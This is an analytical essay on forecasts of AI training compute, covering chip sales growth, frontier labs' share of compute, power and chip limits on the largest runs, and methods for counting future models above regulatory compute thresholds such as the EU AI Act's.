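In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, appear in the sales figures. The 2.5-fold growth is about what you would expect from spending and chip progress. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by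 about 70% a year, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 for yearly chip progress gives 2.5.

The stock of installed chips has grown faster than that because it was small before the 2023 boom. It tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in the stock must slow towards the same rate, and this seems to be happening. Jason Li's November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6-fold over a year.

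The largest run could grow four- or fivefold a year, faster than the world's compute, because runs got longer and the leading labs took a bigger share of the world's chips. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI included, the share was probably below half. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, smaller developers and image generators.

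These shares are rough estimates. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running by then, and if it takes two, 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later put OpenAI at 1.74 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million, which together is 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million.

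OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the two labs start with 20% and keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in

ln(2) ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years

and passes 80% within five. The table also has a column for a world that grows 2.6-fold, the more recent figure.

| Years from the start | Labs' share if the world grows 3× a year | Labs' share if the world grows 2.6× a year |
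|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Once the labs have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world makes new ones. For it to keep quadrupling each year, sales of computing power would have to quadruple too. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold a year. You's projection starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, almost 1% of world output. At 2.7-fold growth, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, close to a fifth of current world output. He thinks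 this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise the labs' computing power would grow more slowly, but it would still grow, because even flat spending adds new and better chips every year.

Lenders don't seem to be the immediate obstacle to larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lenders had a promise from Broadcom or Google, which profit from the expansion, to cover part of any losses. One group of investors lent $4.5 billion for chips without such a promise and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. This is decent evidence that labs can borrow tens of billions of dollars against future revenue, but not strong evidence about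 whether they could borrow trillions.

The supply of chips limits the largest run less tightly than all this might suggest, because labs use only a little of their compute for any one run. Suppose OpenAI had put every chip it had at the end of 2025 into a single nine-month run, at one-third utilisation and using fast 8-bit arithmetic:

(1.74 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^15) × 1/3 × (2.4 × 10^7) = 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP

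That is about 28 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's run. OpenAI couldn't have done this in practice, since its chips are spread across many sites and about half of its compute serves customers. But a lab with this much room to reallocate compute can make its largest run ten times bigger without buying more chips. It can also quadruple its total compute without setting a new record for the size of a training run, which may be roughly what happened after early 2025.

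### A forecast that the money would run out

People have predicted the end of compute growth before. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University extrapolated a trend that OpenAI had published four years earlier, in which the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. CSET calculated that if the trend continued, the cost of one training run would overtake US GDP in June 2026 if computing prices stayed flat, or in May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. Chips would run out sooner, since by December 2025 a single model would need every processor in every cloud data centre for three years.

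CSET concluded that the 3.4-month doubling trend was "likely to break soon", and that growth would slow rather than stop. It was right, but the trend had already broken. GPT-3 fell below it, and CSET noted that a trillion-parameter model released in October 2021 would have been a year behind it. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest training run would have reached about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by September 2026, more than a thousand times what GPT-6 Astra used.

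CSET's individual cost estimates also hold up well. CSET expected a successor a hundred times the size of GPT-3 to need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP) and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 took about half that compute. The next larger model CSET considered had 100 trillion parameters and would need 83,000 processors for a year and cost more than $2 billion. That is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly the same as the compute used to train Grok-3.

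CSET went wrong in what it expected next. It called $2 billion a very high price, though within reach of a nation-state, and a private company reached that scale of compute three years later. It also worried that models were becoming too large to split across processors, and expected future progress to rely far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. Efficiency did improve quickly, but the largest run also grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. A reader who concluded only that the trend was about to break would have badly underestimated growth in compute over the next four years.

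Epoch AI's argument about the labs' share has the same form, an exponential running into a slower one, but its date is much less certain. CSET's trend was so steep that a tenfold error in the number of chips moved its deadline by only a year. The labs' share grows by a factor of only 4/3 a year, so small errors in the growth rates change the date a lot. The labs would need nine years to get from 20% to 80% if they grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold while the world tripled. They would need a little over three years if they quadrupled while the world grew 2.6-fold. The conclusion that the labs can't outgrow the world forever is solid, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on any particular year.

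### Power, chips, data and latency

Money and physical supply both constrain how fast the largest training run can grow. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined how large a run would be technically possible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it, and estimated four limits separately.

| Limit | What might be available by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
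| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Set by the speed of each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency also limits how much training can be done in a given time. In each training step, signals have to pass through all the model's layers and back, which takes a minimum time. More chips can process more text per step, but past a certain amount the extra text teaches the model little, so a bigger run needs more steps. Epoch AI expected power, then chips, to limit training runs well before latency did, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

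Epoch AI's power estimate started from Llama 3.1-405B, whose chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, together cutting the power needed 24-fold. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reached a figure of similar magnitude by extrapolating from more than 500 existing supercomputers. If trends continue, the leading supercomputer in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

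Power looks like less of an obstacle than it did more than two years ago. The biggest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is approaching a gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that pace, a 6-gigawatt site would exist around the start of 2029. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so construction would have to begin soon. Known plans are a little behind the trend in computing power. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had been doubling every seven months. The next big jump on its list is Meta's Hyperion, which is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Colossus 2 already has 1.5 million, which implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months unless another site reaches Hyperion's planned level sooner.

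The outlook for chips has improved more clearly. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be used for training by 2030. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it will pass 100 million in late 2027 and approach 800 million by the end of 2029. One run would then need about an eighth of the world's chips to reach Epoch's central estimate, and much less to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

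Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, published a more detailed projection in 2026. It is one commentator's estimate and has many guesses in it, but its steps are easy to follow. He guesses how much power a leading company will have, assumes it gives about a third or less to pretraining (the initial run that produces a base model), and converts the power into chips. He then assumes three months of training at 40% utilisation. For 2027 he gives the run a gigawatt, or about 800,000 Blackwell processors, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second:

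(8 × 10^5) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

The table sets his numbers beside steady growth from a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

| Year | 5× a year | 4× a year | Nesov | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 6 × 10^29 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 10^29 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 2031 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^30 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 10^29 |

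Nesov expects the largest training run to grow almost fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that. He reaches Epoch AI's 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031, slightly later than Epoch does, and much of the delay comes from his assumption that runs last three months. Nine-month runs on the same chips would reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. His near-term numbers are less secure because they depend on a leading company having about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from the 1.9 that OpenAI had two years earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast is in the low double digits, so his guess is reasonable, but a company's forecast of its own expansion is not neutral evidence.

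He is more pessimistic about data. He assumes 200 trillion usable tokens of distinct training data, half of Epoch AI's lowest figure, and calculates that the largest run in 2031 would ideally have 15 times as much. Developers could still use all the compute by training a larger model for about four passes over the same data. They would get less capability per FLOP, so the effective compute that AGI forecasts depend on would grow more slowly than these figures for raw compute.

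## Counting future models by dividing up total training compute

One way to forecast the number of large AI models is to divide the world's total training compute among models of different sizes and count the models of each size. The size of the largest training run isn't enough to determine how many other large runs there will be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses this method for each year to 2028 to estimate how many foundation models (general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks) would exceed the legal thresholds.

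The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the share of total training compute that goes to the largest run.

### From a compute budget to a list of models

The calculation goes like this:

1. Project the compute available for all AI work. Kumar and Manning assume it grows 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, in which the lower one has three times the weight: 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1.
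2. Take the part that goes to training models that developers release, which is 40% at first and 30% later.
3. Give between 5% and 50% of that part to the largest run.
4. Divide the rest by model size, so that each tenfold step down in size gets about a tenth as much compute.
5. Divide the compute at each size by what one model of that size needs. The result is the number of models.
6. Repeat with different values for the uncertain inputs, to get a median and an interval.

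The fourth step gives smaller models less total compute, but it doesn't reduce their number. If a group of models gets a tenth as much compute as the group above it, and each model needs a tenth as much, both groups have the same number of models.

### About fifteen models in every tenfold band

A shortcut gives nearly the same answers without a simulation and makes it much easier to see what drives the forecast. It follows from a slightly simplified version of Kumar and Manning's assumptions, though it doesn't appear in their paper.

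Call the year's compute for training released models T, and the largest-run share s, so that the largest run is L = s × T. Now suppose that model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with n models in each tenfold band. The top band runs from L/10 to L, and the average model in it has a size of

(1 − 0.1) ÷ ln(10) × L = 0.39 × L

The models in the top band therefore use n × 0.39 × L between them. The next band uses a tenth of that, the one below it a hundredth, and so on. Adding up all the bands gives

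T = n × 0.39 × L × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) = n × L ÷ 2.3

and since L = s × T,

n = 2.3 ÷ s

Kumar and Manning draw s from a lognormal distribution centred on 0.158, halfway between 0.05 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. That central value gives 14.6 models in each band. If developers use 10^27 FLOP in a year to train the models they release, that compute would divide as follows.

| Size of model (FLOP) | Compute for the band | Average model | Number of models |
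|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 15 |
| 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 15 |

The formula also works for other values of s. Kumar and Manning estimate that training released models took a total of about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, which 4.1-fold growth raises to 5.5 × 10^26 in 2024. The largest run they use for 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so s was about 0.07. At that value, the top band should hold about 33 models, compared with their own figure of 31. Epoch AI's forecast uses a different method, and its total training compute is about five times the largest run. That makes s about 0.2 and n about 11.5, compared with 11 in the forecast's median scenario for 2030.

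If every band holds 15 models, the number of new models above a fixed threshold X depends only on how many bands fit between X and the largest run:

new models above X in a year = 15 × log10(L ÷ X)

Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. Working backwards from that count gives a largest run of 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP that year. In the table, the largest run then grows 4.1-fold a year.

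| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total by year's end | Kumar and Manning's median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 16 | 23 | 24 |
| 2027 | 4.9 × 10^27 | 25 | 49 | 47 |
| 2028 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 35 | 83 | 81 |

Above 10^25 FLOP, the shortcut gives 143 new models from 2025 to 2028. Reaching Kumar and Manning's median of 165 would take another 22 from before 2025. That number is about right, since the formula with s = 0.07 gives 19 such models for 2024 alone, and GPT-4 and a few others came out in 2023. Above 10^27 FLOP, the shortcut gives one model in 2026, about 12 in total by the end of 2027 and 31 by the end of 2028.

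### Why the count speeds up but isn't exponential

When the largest run grows 4.1-fold, it moves up by log10(4.1) = 0.61 of a band. At 15 models a band, each year therefore brings about nine more new models above 10^26 FLOP than the year before. After n years, counting 2025 as the first, the total is

7 × n + 4.6 × n × (n − 1)

This is a quadratic, so the total grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, which is how Kumar and Manning describe the growth in the workshop version of their paper. The total more than triples in 2026, roughly doubles in 2027 and grows by about 70% in 2028. Extrapolating the first year's growth as an exponential would give around 250 models by the end of 2028, three times as many as the quadratic gives.

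This is because developers use their extra compute to train bigger models. With 4.1 times the compute, they train the same number of models as before, each with 4.1 times as much compute. If they stopped making models bigger and used all the growth to train more of them, the number of new models would grow 4.1-fold a year. In the forecast, the number of models above a fixed threshold rises only because the whole range of model sizes shifts upwards.

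### Whose growth rate is it?

The lower of the two growth rates, 3.4, comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow about 1.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives 3.4, which is the growth rate of the leading company's compute, but Kumar and Manning apply it to everyone's.

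Compared with the threefold growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, Dean's figure for the world was too low and Kumar and Manning's 4.1 is too high. But 4.1 is close to OpenAI's growth that year, and there is a case for using a leading company's rate because a handful of labs train most of the very large models. The 6.3 is harder to defend, because sales of computing power last grew that fast in 2023.

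Fortunately, the growth rate matters less than one might expect, because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Starting from the same 7 models in 2025, the shortcut gives these totals above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028:

| Growth in training compute per year | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2.25× | 60 |
| 3× | 71 |
| 3.4× | 76 |
| 4.1× | 83 |
| 6.3× | 100 |

Using Dean's rate for the world throughout would lower the forecast by a little over a quarter and the total compute available in 2028 by more than 80%.

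### How much compute goes into released models?

The 40% training share also comes from Dean, who gives it for OpenAI in 2024 and describes that part of the forecast as exploratory. It covers all of OpenAI's training runs. The share used for the final training runs of released models seems to be much smaller. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax.

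Those percentages leave out the cost of serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. The final training runs cost about $480 million, or 7% of the total. Their share of operations is probably higher than their share of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, but that difference seems unlikely to raise 7% to 40%.

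Errors in the assumed training share mostly cancel out, because Kumar and Manning's projection starts from the compute of models that developers had already released. If the share is wrong by the same factor every year, the forecast stays the same. It is affected only when the share changes over time. A drop from 40% to 30% makes the largest run a quarter smaller and removes about two new models a year above any fixed threshold well below the largest run. Dean expects the share at the leading company to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, which would remove between four and five a year.

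A shift from pretraining to post-training, the further training of an existing model, could matter more. Dean expects the leading company to do no large pretraining runs in 2027 and to use at least 90% of its training compute on post-training. Dividing up the compute budget would still count that compute as new models, although the company might have only one new base model, or none. The legal count could rise or fall. Epoch AI notes that EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, so one base model could produce several models that regulators count separately.

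### How concentrated is training?

The number of models in each band is inversely proportional to the largest-run share, s, so overestimating s by a factor of two halves the estimated count. This share can be treated as the leading company's share of the industry's training compute multiplied by the fraction of that company's training compute that goes into its largest run.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the second fraction. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, the run used about 63,000 H100 chips for 2,900 hours at $2.12 per chip-hour:

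63,000 × 2,900 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

This is about 80% of what OpenAI spent on final runs for the models it released over roughly a year. If five companies of equal size each put 80% of their training into their largest run, each of those runs would take 0.8 ÷ 5 = 16% of the industry's total, almost exactly Kumar and Manning's central value. The share would fall to 5% with sixteen such companies, and would reach 50% only if one company did more than 60% of all the training.

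The next table shows the shortcut's results at both ends of the range. For each year, all three columns use the same total budget.

| | s = 0.05 | s = 0.158 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2028 (FLOP) | 6 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 |
| New models within tenfold of the largest, per year | 46 | 15 | 5 |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP, 2025–2028 | 347 | 143 | 53 |
| New models above 10^26 FLOP, 2025–2028 | 165 | 83 | 35 |
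| New models above 10^27 FLOP, 2025–2028 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
| New models above 10^28 FLOP, 2025–2028 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The range for 10^26 FLOP, 35 to 165, is slightly wider than Kumar and Manning's 90% interval of 45 to 148. Varying the growth rate from 2.25 to 6.3 moves the total only from 60 to 100. Forecasters who want a narrower interval should therefore study how companies divide their training compute before improving their projections of chip supply.

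Concentration has the opposite effect on the largest models. If the largest run uses only 5% of total training compute, developers train many models above 10^26 FLOP but none above 10^28 by the end of 2028. If it uses half, the first model above 10^28 arrives in 2027. With many competitors, the first model of a new size would arrive later, but models of that size would then become common faster.

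### A test with little data

Kumar and Manning also tried their method on the years 2020 to 2023, where they could compare the results with models that already existed. This test is useful, but it provides little evidence about the thresholds in the forecast, because three of the four years came before GPT-4 and contain no models above even the lowest threshold. The test can show whether the method gets the spread of smaller models roughly right. Applying the method to models a thousand times larger requires assuming that developers will keep spacing out their models relative to the largest run as they did before.

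Four years also give only four values for the largest-run share, and each depends on a single model. The 2024 figure of 0.07 is within Kumar and Manning's range but less than half their central value.

Missing data makes this worse. Epoch AI's database lists 70 notable base models for 2023, but training compute is known for only 44 of them. If some of the other 26 were large, total training compute was higher than it appears. In that case, unless one of them was also the largest run, the true value of s was lower and the true number of models per band was higher. Kumar and Manning's interval is wide enough to cover much of this error, but correcting for the missing data would probably raise the number of models.

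### Fixed and moving thresholds

With a fixed threshold, a regulator's work grows every year even if no new companies enter the field. By the shortcut's estimate, developers will release 31 new models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 50 in 2028, nearly one a week. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's enforcement unit at 36 in July. With 165 models by the end of 2028, that would be four to five models per staff member, although companies will have withdrawn some of the older models by then.

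Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to raise the threshold but doesn't require it to do so on any schedule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the article sets no formula for updates, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

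Moving to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the total for 2028, from 165 to 81. It would also only buy time. At 4.1-fold growth, the largest run gets ten times bigger in

1 ÷ log10(4.1) = 1.6 years

so the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold again about every 20 months to keep the number of new models from growing.

A moving threshold does this automatically. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports the general idea of a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The regulator would have about 21 models to watch at the end of each year: 15 new ones and six from the previous year that are still above the threshold.

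That steadiness comes mostly from assuming that s has the same range every year, which means the number of models near the largest run can't have a trend. Kumar and Manning's figure for 2024 was 31, about twice the forecast for the following years, because the largest run took a smaller share. The count under a moving threshold is more sensitive to concentration than the count under a fixed one. Across the range for s, it varies about tenfold, from 5 to 46, while the 2028 total above 10^26 FLOP varies less than fivefold. A regulator who chose a moving threshold to get a predictable workload could still see that workload triple.

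A threshold tied to the largest training run is also hard to apply, because the leading developers no longer publish the size of their runs. An estimate of the largest run that was off by a factor of two would add or remove four or five models out of 15. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Companies would also find it harder to plan, because whether a new model was covered could depend on the size of a rival's run.

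A more serious problem with raising any threshold is that better training methods make the exempted models more capable. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after 20 months a new model with slightly less compute than the former record-holder falls below the cut-off, although its training is six times as efficient. If danger depends on absolute capability, this is a strong argument for a fixed threshold, or even a falling one. A moving threshold makes more sense if the regulator mainly cares about new capabilities that nobody has had a chance to study.

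*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using training compute alone, partly because efficiency gains may force very frequent updates and because compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. It still considers compute perhaps the most attractive cost-based measure. Developers can estimate it before training a model, and data centre operators may be able to check it.

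A regulator limited mainly by staff could start from the number of models it can handle. Rearranging the shortcut, a regulator able to examine N new models a year would set its threshold at

X = L × 10^(−N ÷ 15)

With room for 30 models, that is a hundredth of the largest run, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the forecast for 2028. But the regulator would need to use the latest measured value of L, not a growth rate written into law in advance. If a legislature had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, and made it rise 4.1-fold a year, the threshold would have reached almost 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. That is about the size of GPT-6 Astra's run, so the law would now cover at most one publicly known model.

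## Counting future models from the spread of past model sizes

Kumar and Manning start from a compute budget and work out how many models it would be enough to train. Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast instead extrapolates the number of notable models that developers publish each year, then works out how large those models will be. Developers have always trained a few models near the largest size of the time and many more that were far smaller. The forecast assumes that they will keep doing so in roughly the same proportions.

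In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. More than 100 of those exceed 10^27 FLOP.

### From past sizes to a future count

The method has five steps:

1. Project the largest run of each year from the price of the cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run.
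2. Measure how past model sizes were spread. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, recorded how far above or below the line each model fell, and rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1.
3. Reshape the top of that distribution until the assumed number of models falls within a factor of ten of the largest run. The total number of models stays the same.
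4. Draw one size at random for each notable model expected that year.
5. Count the sizes above the threshold, and repeat many times to get a range.

The first step is easy to reproduce. Middle values for the price, speed and utilisation of an H100, including its servers and networking, give about 1.4 × 10^10 useful operations per second for each dollar in mid-2023. At 1.3-fold growth a year, that becomes 8 × 10^10 by the start of 2030. Runs begin at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year, to roughly six months. The median scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, so its largest run is:

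(2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP

A model of 10^26 FLOP would then be less than a two-thousandth of the size of the largest.

The same calculation for the start of 2025, with a $3 billion cluster, gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to Grok-3's training compute. The largest run therefore grows about 3.4-fold a year between those two dates, although Epoch AI describes the median scenario as continuing a 4.6-fold trend. The growth is slower partly because Epoch AI cut the price of the 2030 cluster from about $300 billion after checking how much power all the models would need.

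### Three stories about AI progress

Epoch AI varied three inputs between scenarios: the price of the largest cluster, the number of notable models a year, and how many of those models come close in size to the largest run. The sizes of the largest runs in the table come from the calculation above.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
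| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 4 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, within tenfold of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Anyone choosing between the columns has to predict how AI progress will go and how much investors will pay for it, even though AGI isn't an input.

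In the conservative scenario, AI disappoints over the two years after the forecast. Companies finish the clusters already under construction, such as one of 400,000 Nvidia chips worth about $17 billion, but spending soon levels off, and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs. Epoch AI assumed a plateau rather than a crash because compute had grown for 15 years and companies had already announced large building plans. The total still reaches 61 models above 10^26 FLOP, since a training run of that size is small for a $30 billion cluster.

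In the median scenario, AI revenue and investment keep growing quickly until 2030, when shortages of power and chips slow their growth. The scenario includes no assumption about whether AGI arrives.

In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and expect trillions of dollars in revenue within a decade. Labs avoid bureaucratic delays and build faster than expected. The money also spreads across many developers, so 56 models released in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest.

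That last assumption doesn't follow from the others. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might reasonably accept the trillion-dollar cluster but think only two or three companies will be able to afford anything similar. None of the three scenarios covers this case. Epoch AI concedes that the low spending and high concentration in the conservative scenario don't have to go together either. It combined them to get the lowest plausible count.

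The figure of 56 is also partly based on staff opinion. It comes from assuming that 18% of notable models will be near the top, and Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to match an earlier staff forecast. In that forecast, from July 2024, the average 90th-percentile estimate was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. In March 2025, thirteen staff members also gave forecasts of spending and of models near the top, and the scenarios roughly agree with them. Comparing the scenarios with staff forecasts is a sensible way to check for mistakes, but the agreement isn't independent evidence.

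The forecast leaves out algorithmic progress, which could raise or lower spending. Better methods would make the next generation of models more valuable and attract more money. But if capabilities were approaching a limit, better methods would help developers reach it sooner, and they would then lose interest in larger training runs.

Epoch AI did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Its 80% intervals cover only hardware, run length and the spread of model sizes, so they are too narrow to represent the overall uncertainty about the number of models.

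### Which inputs matter, and when

Epoch AI tested which inputs most affect the results by changing each one from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others constant, and measuring the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

The number of models assumed to be near the largest training run matters most to the count in 2025 but hardly matters by 2030. In 2025, a model at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is itself near the top, so assuming more models there directly raises the count. By 2030, the largest run is thousands of times the threshold. A model in the middle of the range already exceeds the threshold, so moving it to the top doesn't change the count.

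The total number of notable models matters steadily more over time, because once most new models exceed 10^26 FLOP, the count above that threshold depends mainly on how many models there are. The spread of model sizes matters throughout, since using the 2010 spread instead of the 2017 one can change the count by up to a factor of two. The spread varied a lot from year to year between 2010 and 2024, with no clear trend.

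Spending has a smaller effect than either, and hardware progress and run length have very little. This ranking holds only when the threshold is far below the compute of the largest run. For 10^28 FLOP, the first model arrives two years earlier in the aggressive scenario than in the conservative one, in large part because of the size of the biggest cluster.

The total number of models matters a lot by 2030 but is hard to extrapolate. The number of notable models with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021. The aggressive scenario treats the whole fall as a reporting delay and continues the earlier 25% yearly growth. The median uses the average yearly growth since 2010, which is 18%. The conservative scenario adds three or four models a year. Linear growth of this kind fits the 2010–2024 data slightly better than an exponential, but the exponential fits better when the data start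 in 2000.

More recent numbers favour the lower assumptions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the same database and counts 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2025 count will probably rise as Epoch AI adds more models, since less prominent ones can take months to enter the database and citations take years to build up. Still, 18% annual growth from 119 would have given about 166 models in 2025, so it would take about 70 late additions to close the gap.

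### The back-test and the power check

Epoch AI tested the method by withholding recent data and predicting how many new models there would be in 2024. With data up to 2022, the predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5, which is respectable for a five-year forecast across such a big change in the field. However, an error of five matters much more for a threshold that six models pass than for one that 40 pass.

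The test covered only part of the method, because it extrapolated the trend in training compute directly instead of predicting investment. It therefore can't show whether a $200 billion or a $30 billion cluster is the better guess for 2030. Both versions also predicted the same single year.

Epoch AI checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these models together. It added up the compute for each year's models, worked out how many of the best available chips would be needed if they ran all year, and multiplied by the power per chip. The median scenario needs about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the generating capacity of Pennsylvania. The aggressive scenario needs 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 700 in 2030, and its hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, more than a tenth of world output. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

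It considered 50 gigawatts feasible because it expected about 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, half of which would then go to training. Epoch AI repeated the 100-gigawatt figure in a later study with the electricity research institute EPRI. That study also found that training, experiments and serving users each took about a third of AI power in 2025. At that share, training would get about 33 of the 100 gigawatts.

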